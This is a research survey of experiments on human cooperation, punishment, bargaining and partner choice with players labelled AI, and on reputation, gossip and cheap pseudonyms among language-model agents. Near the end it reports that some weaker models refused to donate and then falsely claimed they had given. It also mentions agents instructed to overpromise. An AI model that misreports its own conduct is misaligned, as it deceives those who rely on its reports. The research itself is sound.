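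The reason it mattered is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. But students who heard "a fixed computer program" also learned that their opponent followed a rule they could not change, so they had no reason to refuse in the hope of better treatment. Those who heard "a fixed opponent" may have taken this to mean only that they would have the same partner throughout. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some people that the computer will adapt to how they play.

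People who try extortion on each other have less success. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion worked only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

### Rejecting an AI's unfair offers

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to tell whether someone defects to punish a partner or for another reason. The ultimatum game gives clearer evidence. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes.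 Someone who rejects 2 euros out of 10 gives up 2 euros to stop the proposer from getting 8.

Dvorak and colleagues included this game in their main experiment, which had 2,905 participants. ChatGPT made some of the offers on behalf of a real person, who received the proposer's share if the responder accepted. Responders set the smallest offer they would accept from each kind of proposer, and the averages were 4.17 for ChatGPT and 4.12 for a person. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so people were about as willing to punish an unfair offer from ChatGPT as one from a person.

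Wang and colleagues cited earlier bargaining research as a reason to expect people to demand less fairness from machines. The responders in Dvorak's experiment may have behaved differently because the AI's offer earned money for somebody. The experiment had no treatment in which nobody received ChatGPT's earnings, so it cannot test this explanation.

In some treatments, ChatGPT took over at random with a 50 per cent chance, so rejecting an offer could cost someone money even though they had not chosen to delegate. In others, the person had chosen to delegate. Whether the person had chosen made no significant difference to how prosocially people behaved across the experiment's five games, but the researchers did not report a separate comparison for rejections.

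People offered slightly less when ChatGPT was the responder (4.53 on average) than when a human was (4.81), even though a person received the money in both cases. They may have expected ChatGPT to accept lower offers, but they also reported caring less about equality when the AI decided for the other person.

People's stated views about rejection are consistent with how responders behaved. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged rejecting a low offer to be equally appropriate whether the offer came from a language model or a person. In the dictator game, where the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives, they found a low offer less acceptable from a language model than from a person. These are judgements about what people should do, and they do not show how many would give up money to punish a model.

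### Paying to punish a supposed machine

In a repeated game, punishment can also influence later rounds. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied this with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and could put any number into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so players got back 0.4 tokens for each one they contributed. All the players were people, but the researchers told those in some groups that their three partners were machines.

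In one condition, players could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from another member of the group, but they rarely did. They took about 4 per cent of their opportunities to punish supposed machines and 2 per cent of those to punish people they knew to be human. Punishment was too rare for Makovi and colleagues to fit a statistical model to it, so we can't conclude from this difference that people are keener to punish machines. People also contributed less when they thought their partners were machines, so players in those groups had more low contributions to punish.

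Even rare punishment raised contributions with both kinds of partner, but people still contributed an estimated 1.0 to 4.2 fewer tokens a round with supposed machines. The gap disappeared only when people could choose between punishing and rewarding each partner at the same price. Makovi and colleagues had not predicted this. After looking at the data, they suggest that the possibility of punishment stopped people from testing whether supposed machines would keep rewarding them for smaller contributions.

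The supposed machines were people, who could worry about losing tokens and change what they did. If participants had paid to punish the language models in the 2026 public goods experiment, they might have lost 4 tokens each time without getting higher contributions.

### Whether a person receives the machine's earnings

Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the machine's earnings in games where people chose between a more and a less selfish way to divide money.

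| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | How often people shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants had no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

These figures show how generous people were, not whether they punished. The researchers also estimated how unkind moves affected people's concern for the other player's earnings. Punishment should have reduced that concern, but the estimate was positive even for human partners, at 0.10. Because every earlier move in this game was either kind or unkind, the estimate also includes people's general concern for the other player. When no person received the machine's earnings, the estimate was close to zero.

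Knowing that a person gains from a machine's decisions could make people more willing to punish unfair offers by rejecting them, because someone would lose money, or less willing, because they would be reluctant to hurt that person. An ultimatum game with the six treatments in the table would show which effect is larger.

Most experiments with machine partners don't tell participants where the machine's earnings go. Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 didn't say. In their own experiment, 42 per cent of the participants who received no information said afterwards that nobody got the money. Only 18 per cent of people who read the same instructions without playing said so. The players may have preferred this belief because it made selfishness easier to justify.

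Outside the laboratory, a company usually receives the money an AI player earns, though many companies do not disclose this. Labeling the player as an AI does not correct the impression that nobody loses when people cheat a machine, or that nobody gains when a machine cheats them. Disclosing who receives the earnings could correct both impressions.

When a person makes the final decision, using an AI does not seem to protect them from blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. The content of the advice affected how much participants punished, but whether it came from an AI or a human made little difference.

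### Who has to bear the loss

A fixed program does not change its code when it loses points, so one could argue that punishment deters an AI only if it reaches the owner, who can replace the program, or the training process that shapes its behaviour. Hilbe's extortioner kept to the same rule however often people refused to cooperate. An owner who could see the earnings would have replaced it with the generous program, which made 23 per cent more, but would have kept the extortioner in Wang's long game, where people knew they were playing a computer.

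If the owner does replace the program, most of the benefit may go to other people. The students who held out against the strong extortioner lost money in every round, and only later players would have met a more generous program. Someone who expects to use a service once has little reason to accept a loss to improve it, and can leave the punishing to others.

The owner also has to bear enough of the loss. In the earlier example, betrayal gained 2 points, retaliation cost the traitor 5, and 60 per cent of victims retaliated. Suppose an AI agent's owner receives the whole gain but bears only a share s of the loss. Betrayal is then worth

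2 − 0.6 × s × 5 = 2 − 3s

to the owner. It stops paying only when s is above two thirds. If someone else bears half of the loss, the owner still gains half a point per betrayal on average, even though everyone can identify the agent.

Payments from outside the game can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played 49 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and some could earn a 10-euro bonus for being competitive. Extortionate players earned less in the game itself than generous players did in a treatment without the bonus, because their partners often defected against them, even at a cost to the partners' own earnings. But the bonus more than made up for this loss, so the extortioners did not become more cooperative. A developer could create the same problem by rewarding an AI agent for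 outperforming rival agents while ignoring the deals it loses.

One objection to the argument is that an AI can respond to a threat without feeling anything and without its owner changing it. A planner that maximises its expected score will keep a promise if it predicts that breaking it would lose more points later than it gains now, as cheating a grim-trigger partner usually does. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues describe, people seemed to recognise the difference between wanting something and behaving that way. On average, they rated the idea that machines need or want money at 26 out of 100, but the idea that machines can be programmed to behave as if they want it at 65.

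This objection shows that punishment can deter an AI that doesn't suffer, even if its owner doesn't intervene. But the AI has to plan far enough ahead, and the score it maximises has to include the loss. Kramár and colleagues' conditional deviators ignored later sanctions because they planned one turn at a time, unlike the learned deviator, which the researchers had selected for its results against sanctioning agents.

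Developers decide how far ahead an agent plans and which losses it takes into account. If they build a sales agent to maximise the value of each sale when it closes, a refund the following month has no effect on its choices. The refund can still deter the company that pays it, if the company traces the loss to the agent's conduct and changes what the agent maximises.

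## Choosing partners and forming coalitions when some players are labelled AI

In the two-player experiments, people often cooperated less with a machine, but they could not replace it with another player. When a third player is available, people who distrust an AI can leave it out of a deal, or use that possibility to get better terms from it.

### How a third player changes the incentives

Suppose three players can share 12 points as soon as any two of them agree on a division. A and B can take 6 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 7 and keep 5, and A can respond with a better offer to B or C. Some pair of players can always do better by making a different deal, so no division is stable.

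Now suppose C is an AI and B would give up 1 point to deal with a person instead. C has to offer B more than 7 to beat A's offer of 6, which leaves C with less than 5. A person in C's position would have to offer only a little over 6 and could keep almost 6. B's reluctance therefore leaves C worse off than a person would be, whether C accepts a smaller share or stays out and gets nothing. C would be in a stronger position in a two-player game, because B's only alternative would be no deal.

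An AI label can also help two players choose each other as partners when they have no other reason to. Similarly, some Diplomacy players tried to identify the bot so they could agree on whom to attack.

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) showed that the threat of exclusion can make people cooperate more. Students in groups of 16 each received ten experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds. Every dollar a student put into a common fund paid each member 20 cents. Average contributions fell from 67 per cent of the students' money in the first round to 8 per cent in the last. The same students then played again under a rule that a vote by half of the members would move someone permanently to a poorer group. Those who remained contributed 83 per cent at first and nearly 98 per cent by the twelfth round.

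The students expelled only the lowest and sometimes the next-lowest contributors. The threat of expulsion seems to have mattered more than the expulsions. Groups that played the expulsion game a second time voted out only 1.25 members on average, yet their contributions started at 95 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) note that contributions fell unusually sharply in the final round, when nobody could vote any more.

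This sanction worked because students could recognise one another. They knew one another only by randomly assigned letters, but each student kept the same letter for all 15 rounds, and everyone could see what each letter had contributed. Expulsion also cost the group money, because the people expelled had still been contributing about 6 dollars a round on average, worth 1.20 dollars to each remaining member.

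*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) distinguishes two ways in which choosing partners can support cooperation. Cooperative people can select one another at the start, or players can threaten to leave a partner who takes advantage of them. An AI label can affect the initial selection even if the AI would have behaved well, because people choose before they see how it behaves.

### Bargaining with players labelled AI

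In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States divide 12 points in groups of three. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI. Players did not know which label the others saw for them.

Players bargained by moving around a grid in which each cell stood for one division of the points. If two or three of them stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the round ended with that division. A player who was not on that cell got nothing, even if the division included points for that player. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and lost value steadily until it reached zero after two minutes. The experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round.

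The computer carried out every deal, so nobody had to trust an opponent to keep a promise. If players treated an opponent worse because it was labelled AI, it was not because they feared it would break a deal.

| Labels in the group | Average earnings per round, labelled Human | Average earnings per round, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three Human | 80.5p | |
| Two Human, one AI | 88.2p | 65.9p |
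| One Human, two AI | 87.3p | 75.6p |
| Three AI | | 76.8p |

Across the mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled Human. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups of two Human players and one AI player as in groups of two AI players and one Human player.

The label mostly shifted money from the player labelled AI to the other two. In groups with two Human labels and one AI label, the three players averaged 80.8 pence, almost exactly what players in all-Human groups earned. Compared with players in all-Human groups, the player labelled AI earned about 15 pence less and the other two each earned about 8 pence more. In a prisoner's dilemma, people who refuse to cooperate with a machine often lower their own earnings too, which gives them a reason to stop. The two players labelled Human in these bargaining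 groups had no such reason, because they gained from the AI-labelled player's loss.

### Exclusion and worse terms

Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled Human. When they took part, they earned 87.3 pence on average, compared with 99.6. Multiplying each rate by the matching amount gives an overall gap of 15.0 pence, which Godazgar and colleagues split as follows:

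exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (99.6 + 87.3)/2 ≈ 4.4p

terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × (0.882 + 0.835)/2 ≈ 10.6p

Exclusion thus accounts for 29 per cent of the gap and worse terms for 71 per cent. This calculation describes the deals players made but does not establish what caused them. A player who accepts a small share to avoid exclusion, as C did in the example above, counts as included on worse terms, even though the threat of exclusion produced those terms.

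The game's rules also made it easy to join on poor terms. Once two players had settled on a division, the third had up to ten seconds to accept whatever share they had assigned. All three joined in 58 per cent of the rounds that ended in a deal and had complete records. On average, the last to join received 2.6 points fewer than the first. But players labelled AI were not noticeably more likely to join last, and they received about half a point less than players labelled Human who joined at the same stage.

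In *An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining*, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues (2024) found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of alliances, not because they got smaller shares when included. A test of whether an AI label puts a player at a disadvantage would therefore need to measure both how often labelled players are included in alliances and what share they get.

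Godazgar and colleagues had registered five predictions before collecting their data.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Players labelled AI earn less | Supported |
| Players make two-player deals more often with Human opponents | Supported only for players who were themselves labelled Human |
| Players offer less to AI opponents in their first proposal | Supported |
| Players keep more in two-player deals with AI partners | Not supported |
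| The disadvantage is smaller when the AI acts for a person | Not supported |

When players labelled Human faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, 62.9 per cent of their two-player deals were with the Human opponent. The player labelled AI was therefore left out of about 46 per cent of the two-player deals in these groups, compared with the third expected by chance. When players labelled AI faced one opponent of each kind, 52.8 per cent of their two-player deals were with the Human opponent, which is too close to half to show a preference. Group composition may explain the difference, because two players labelled Human can favour each other, while a single player labelled Human faces two AI opponents and cannot use labels to choose between them.

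The difference in opening offers was clearer. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI made similar offers, 3.2 to the Human and 2.6 to the AI.

The result for the fourth prediction came close to statistical significance. Players kept 5.37 points in two-player deals with AI partners and 5.26 in those with Human partners. The researchers had originally planned a one-sided test for an effect in the predicted direction, which the difference in points would have passed but the difference in money would not. They reported the stricter two-sided test, which neither difference passed. The prediction covered only two-player deals, not the three-player deals in which AI players clearly got less.

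The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. If people started with a mistaken belief that AI players would accept less, experience may not have corrected it, even though the people behind the AI labels were no different from anyone else. A player labelled AI who rejected a low offer risked being left out, and did not know that the label might explain why the offers were low. Accepting such offers could have confirmed the others' belief. Godazgar and colleagues did not measure what players expected, so they cannot separate this explanation from a preference for treating humans better.

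### When the AI acts for a person

Some groups read in their instructions that they might include AI agents trained on human gameplay, while others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The second description implies that the AI acts for a person, which might make people more considerate, as it did in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment.

The gap was 16.0 pence under the first description and 14.8 under the second. The estimated effect of the description was less than a penny, but the margin of error was wide enough that delegation could have reduced the gap by about half or increased it by nearly as much. A test narrowly failed to show that any effect was too small to matter (p = 0.051). So there is little evidence that describing an AI as somebody's delegate protects it, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect.

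The two descriptions may have been too similar to make much difference. Neither named the person who would lose money, and players may have assumed in both cases that someone would gain. Bargaining over a fixed pot could also reduce the effect of knowing that a person is involved, since people try to get a large share from other people too.

If the gap carries over to real negotiations, someone who sends an AI to bargain could get a worse deal than by going in person, even if the AI bargains just as well. But the experiment did not involve real delegation, and an actual agent might bargain better or worse than its owner. The participants did not seem put off. When they were asked afterwards whether they would delegate future negotiations to an AI, their answers averaged 4.1 on a six-point scale, on the side of agreement.

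### Choosing between humans and more generous bots

Godazgar's study had no real AI players, so participants could not learn how AI players behave. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 human participants and real bots that ran on the language model GPT-4o. The bots were more generous than people.

In each round, a person called the selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or invest them with one candidate. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return. The selector therefore gained from investing only if the candidate returned more than 10. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their answers.

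Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots. The computer formed new trios every round and did not identify individual players. A selector could learn how candidates in the group tended to behave but could not track any one candidate's record. The bots received the rules and an invented personality, but no instructions about strategy and no memory of earlier rounds.

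In the first experiment, nobody told the participants that the groups included bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and human candidates 11.4. Selectors would have earned more on average by choosing bots, but they chose humans in 45 per cent of rounds and bots in 41 per cent, and kept their points in the rest.

Selectors could have used answer length to tell bots from humans, since the bots' answers averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48. Always choosing the candidate with the longer answer would have picked the more profitable one in about 76 per cent of rounds. The real selectors picked the more profitable candidate in only 63 per cent of rounds, even in the second half of the game.

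Selectors gave humans credit for the bots' generosity. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* that selectors at first expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, slightly less than the 12.9 they returned. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points from humans, who returned only 9.7. They underestimated what bots would return throughout, by an average of 5.4 points.

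In the all-human comparison groups, selectors expected 12.8 points on average and candidates returned 12.3, so people do not simply become too optimistic about one another as they play. Unidentified humans in this study gained from the bots' generosity, whereas in Cicero's games, according to the commentators, an unidentified bot gained from the vengefulness of the humans around it.

### How a mixed pool hides a good record

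Jiang and colleagues describe the selectors' learning with a standard model, in which an expectation moves part of the way towards each new result:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (return − old expectation).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The full model has four such rates, because a return from either a human or a bot can change what the selector expects of humans, bots or both.

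For example, suppose α is 0.3, bots always return 19 points, humans always return 11, and the selector starts by expecting 12 from everyone. With labels, each return changes only the selector's expectation for that kind of candidate, whereas without labels it changes a single expectation for the whole pool.

| | Labels: expected from bots / humans | No labels: expected from anyone |
|---|---|---|
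| At the start | 12 / 12 | 12 |
| After a bot returns 19 | 14.1 / 12 | 14.1 |
| After a human then returns 11 | 14.1 / 11.7 | 13.2 |
| After many rounds with both kinds | 19 / 11 | About 15 |

An experienced selector who is offered one human and one bot, both labelled, chooses the bot and gets 19 points. Without labels, the selector can only choose at random and gets 15 points on average, because half of the investments that would have gone to bots go to humans, who return 8 points less.

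A mixed pool can also stop people from investing. Suppose only a quarter of the candidates are bots, which return 19 points, and the rest are humans, who return 6. The average return is then 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.25, less than the 10 points a selector keeps by not investing. A selector who cannot tell the candidates apart should therefore stop investing, and so misses the higher return from the bots.

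The selectors' reported expectations partly fit this example. In the first experiment they expected nearly the same from humans (12.8 points) as from bots (13.7 points). The model with separate expectations for humans and bots predicted these reports better than a single-expectation model only when players could see who was a bot. Pooling explains why the two estimates were so close. It doesn't explain why both were so low, since a selector who simply averaged the returns would have expected about 15 points from both.

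### What happened when the bots had labels

In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a human or a bot. The groups played ten rounds, and the third experiment repeated this with 18.

| Condition | Chose a human | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, first experiment | 45% | 41% |
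| Labels, first two of 10 rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Labels, last five of 10 rounds | 39% | 54% |
| No labels, last nine of 18 rounds | 41% | 50% |

Labels put the bots at a disadvantage in the first two rounds but helped them later. By the last round, selectors expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a human. Over the whole game, selectors earned an average of 2.7 points a round less than the best possible when there were labels, compared with 3.9 less when there were none.

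Selectors' early preference for humans does not seem to have come from low expectations of the bots. In the first two rounds, they expected bots to return 13.7 points and humans 12.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Guilt about exploiting a partner cannot explain the preference either, because selectors have no chance to exploit anyone. They may have wanted the points that a candidate kept to go to a person. If so, they either lost this preference or put their own earnings ahead of it once they saw how much more the bots returned.

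In the longer game, bots also overtook humans in groups without labels, so a generous bot may not need disclosure to win in the end. However, selectors in these unlabelled groups became more likely to keep their points as the game went on, especially if they were bad at predicting returns. In labelled groups, selectors who turned away from humans tended to choose bots instead.

Human candidates competing with labelled bots returned less of each investment in the second half of the ten-round game, unlike the students, who became more generous under the threat of expulsion. Keeping more made up for being chosen less often. In the 18-round game it no longer did, and the human candidates earned less in the second half.

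The human candidates shared a single reputation. If one of five humans returned 10 more points in every round, selectors would raise their expectation of all humans by only 2 points, and the other four would get four fifths of the benefit. By contrast, the students who faced expulsion each kept the same letter, so a student who contributed more was safer from expulsion.

### Why the label's effect faded in one experiment but not the other

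In both experiments, people played at least ten rounds with clearly visible labels. In the experiment with GPT-4o bots, they learned to prefer the players labelled AI, but in Godazgar's bargaining game those players stayed at a disadvantage.

One reason is that people could learn something useful from the label only when real bots were playing. Bots returned about 7 points more than humans, so a selector who noticed this could earn more by choosing them. In the bargaining game, the players labelled AI were ordinary participants who behaved like everyone else, so nobody could learn from experience that an AI was the better partner. The majority could also gain by giving an AI player less, since the points came out of a fixed pot, whereas selectors lost points by avoiding a generous bot.

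The bargaining groups were also fixed. Their members had ten rounds to learn how each opponent behaved and could then have ignored the labels, but the gap remained. Jiang's selectors met a new combination of candidates every round, so the label was their most direct way to connect a candidate with the earlier behaviour of others like it. Candidates could also make promises in their messages, and labels helped selectors learn that bots kept their promises while humans often returned less than promised. Godazgar's players could communicate only through their moves on the grid. Anwar and Georgalos had found much more cooperation with GPT-5.2 when people could talk to it, so the lack of messages may have helped preserve the gap.

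After each round, Jiang's selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, so even someone who avoided bots could find out what a bot would have returned. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn only how their chosen partner behaves, so they have few chances to change their minds about an AI they avoid. Recovery from an early bias could then take much longer than it did in this experiment.

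Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, gave people much less information. Three people and a bot, which was labelled either human or AI, contributed to a common fund for ten rounds and saw only the group's total. Among 236 participants, the label made no detectable difference to contributions, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 5 tokens out of 100. They suggest that people pay less attention to labels when they cannot see who contributed what. The rules could also explain the result. Each contribution benefited everyone equally, so a person could not give less to the AI without giving less to the other two humans, and nobody could exclude the AI.

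A further experiment could separate the effects of the label from those of how the AI bargains. Real bots that offer more than people usually do could play the 12-point game under true and false labels. If players labelled AI still got worse terms after several rounds of generous offers, that would suggest a preference for humans that good conduct does not easily overcome.

The generosity of Jiang's bots came from one model with minimal instructions. Given the same questions, four of five other language models also returned more than people did. A company could still instruct its agent to promise a great deal and return little. If every agent were labelled only "AI", people would average that agent's returns with those of the generous ones, just as selectors without labels averaged bots with humans. People would need a separate record for each agent to choose the honest ones.

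## Lasting names: reputation, fresh identities and many copies of one model

When each agent has its own record, people can refuse to deal with a cheat they have never met. Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, because players help those who have helped others. It breaks down if the record leaves out facts that matter, or if a cheat can take a new name.

### How strangers can punish a cheat

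Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied indirect reciprocity in 1998 with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which no two players meet twice and each player alternates between donor and recipient.

If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does, selfish players never give, because nobody will repay them. If everyone sees the full history, they can help only recipients who have never cheated. A donor then pays c in this round and receives b in the next, if there is a next round. With a continuation probability of δ, giving is worthwhile when

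δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

If a donor gives up 1 point to give another player 5, the threshold is 0.2. At δ = 0.8, the donor gains 4 points on average a round later.

Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible under the same condition when the others see only a public message from the recipient, as long as recipients tell the truth. It is also an equilibrium for every donor to refuse, because a good record brings no benefit if no donor acts on it.

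### What the record has to show

In the simplest scoring rule, which Nowak and Sigmund called image scoring, a player's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. The score does not show whom the player refused. Suppose donor B meets D, who has cheated others. If B refuses, it saves 1 point but lowers its own score, and the next donor may refuse B. B would then lose 5 points with a probability of 0.8, or 4 on average, so it does better to help D. Everyone else who cares about their score has the same reason to help, so D goes unpunished.

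Under a better rule, refusing to help counts as cheating only if the recipient had a good reputation at the time. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the leading eight, that can sustain cooperation by taking the recipient's reputation into account when judging a donor's action.

Some rules also count helping a cheat as bad conduct, which targets players who always cooperate and leave the punishing to others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether a record needs this much detail. The extra detail can help in theory, but simpler rules based only on a player's own actions seem to describe people's behaviour better.

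The more detailed rules also require people to agree on who has cheated. If B thinks D is a cheat but C thinks D is honest, C lowers its opinion of B when B refuses to cooperate with D. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Christian Hilbe and others, which found that leading-eight rules can become unstable when observers form private opinions from incomplete information. A shared public record avoids such disagreements, but it spreads any mistake to everyone.

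### Acting like a committed retaliator

A lasting name can also make revenge worthwhile even when it loses points in the current game. This was not possible in Cicero's league, where players were anonymous. If later opponents know how a player responded to earlier betrayals, the player may want to show them that it retaliates. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in papers published in 1982 that even a player with no commitment to retaliate may gain by acting as if it had one, as long as the others are unsure whether it does.

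In the earlier example, an attacker gains 2 points from a stab, but if the victim retaliates, the attacker loses 5 points and the victim loses 3. Suppose the victim also loses 4 points from being stabbed, and the same player meets several possible attackers in turn, each of whom knows what happened before. They believe with probability p that this player always retaliates. In fact, it is an opportunist, which retaliates only when it expects to gain.

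An opportunist has no reason to retaliate against the last attacker, so that attacker holds back only if p is at least 0.4.

The second-to-last attacker is more likely to face retaliation. If the opportunist lets this stab go unpunished, it reveals that it is an opportunist, and it will lose 4 points when the last attacker stabs it too. It loses only 3 points by retaliating. When p is at least 0.4, the opportunist therefore always retaliates, which deters the last attacker.

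When p is lower, retaliating every time would not work, because the last attacker would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, the opportunist retaliates at the rate that leads anyone who sees it retaliate to raise their estimate from p to 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of retaliation is then p/0.4. This deters the second-to-last attacker if it is at least 0.4, so p must be at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

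Each additional attacker multiplies the threshold by 0.4. With five attackers to come, the first one holds back even if it sees only about a 1 per cent chance of facing a committed retaliator. The opportunist is then safe at first without retaliating.

An AI agent can use this strategy only if others have some doubt about how it works. If they know that it never retaliates at a loss, p is zero and stays zero no matter how many attackers are still to come. The agent also has to plan across encounters. Cicero's planner planned only for the score in the current game, so it would not have given up 3 points in one game to save 4 in the next, even under a lasting name.

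### The price of a new name

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheat cannot escape it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can take a new name for free, as people often can online. In their model, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. They see the full history of each other's current name, but cannot tell a cheat using a new name from a real newcomer.

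The payoffs used earlier show how much a name has to cost. Suppose everyone trusts newcomers and the continuation probability is 0.8. A player who cheats gets 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. If the game continues, it needs a new name at a price of F points to regain the others' trust. Cheating therefore does not pay when

0.8F ≥ 7, or F ≥ 8.75.

An honest player pays this price once, out of an expected total of 150 points, while a player who cheats in every round pays it again each time the game continues. If names cost only 5 points, the cheater would average 37 − 0.8 × 5 = 33 points a round, 3 more than an honest player.

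If names are free, the players need another way to discourage cheaters from starting again under a new one. They could all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick suggest instead that newcomers "pay their dues". An established player sometimes defects against a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. On eBay, for example, sellers might make a new buyer wait until a cheque cleared but send goods to an established buyer at once.

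In Friedman and Resnick's version of the game, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If a fifth of the players leave after each round, the average stay is five rounds, as it is at δ = 0.8. In a large population, established players then have to defect in about 69 per cent of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better if players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore score less because any newcomer could be a cheat.

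An entry fee would avoid this mistreatment, but a fee that is trivial for one player can be impossible for another. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. If each player has a 90 per cent chance of staying for another round, the fee has to be about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and buying new names. A poor player expects to gain only 10 from the whole game, so it stays out. A large company and a hobbyist registering AI agents could differ in much the same way.

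Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies the new name with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. The intermediary knows who has received a name but not which name. Other players can then refuse to trust anyone without such a certificate. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the owner's identity, because an owner who could get one name per agent could get more names by making more copies of the agent.

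### Language models with gossip and records

In a 2024 study, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, but the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium for selfish players. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in games with no fixed end and told them to maximise their own long-term payoffs. No two agents met twice. In one condition, the recipient sent a public message after each round, whose tone could range from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors gave.

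| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The results match the theory closely. Six of the eight models never gave when nobody else would find out, and all eight gave much more often when the recipient could tell the others. When the games had a known last round, the models the researchers class as reasoning models mostly did not give, even with gossip, while some of the others still gave often. Each figure in the table averages only five runs, and the gossip results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs.

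The researchers also tested false gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the reports with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the liars. In another test, donors could report on their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly, but some weaker models refused to give and then claimed they had given. These lies reduced the weaker models' long-term earnings.

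The agents also had to understand the reports the same way. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not say which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Explaining what the digits meant helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a sentence can explain why a player refused to help, and a scoring rule needs that information to distinguish punishment from cheating.

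Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. The six models they tested always defected in one-shot social dilemmas. Under the reputation rule, the models changed partners each round and saw records of their partners' past games. Other rules let them play repeatedly with one partner, sign contracts that moved payments between them, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. Contracts and mediators worked best, perhaps because neither requires a player to judge a partner's character from past moves.

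They also found that repeated play produced much less cooperation between models when their partners varied. People respond similarly, cooperating 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the language models in that study did not show this drop, even though they had information about the partner arrangement, and several cooperated more than people did. The comparison used only one set of human data and one set of payoffs. If deployed agents also kept cooperating as partners changed, a cheat could exploit them without a good reputation.

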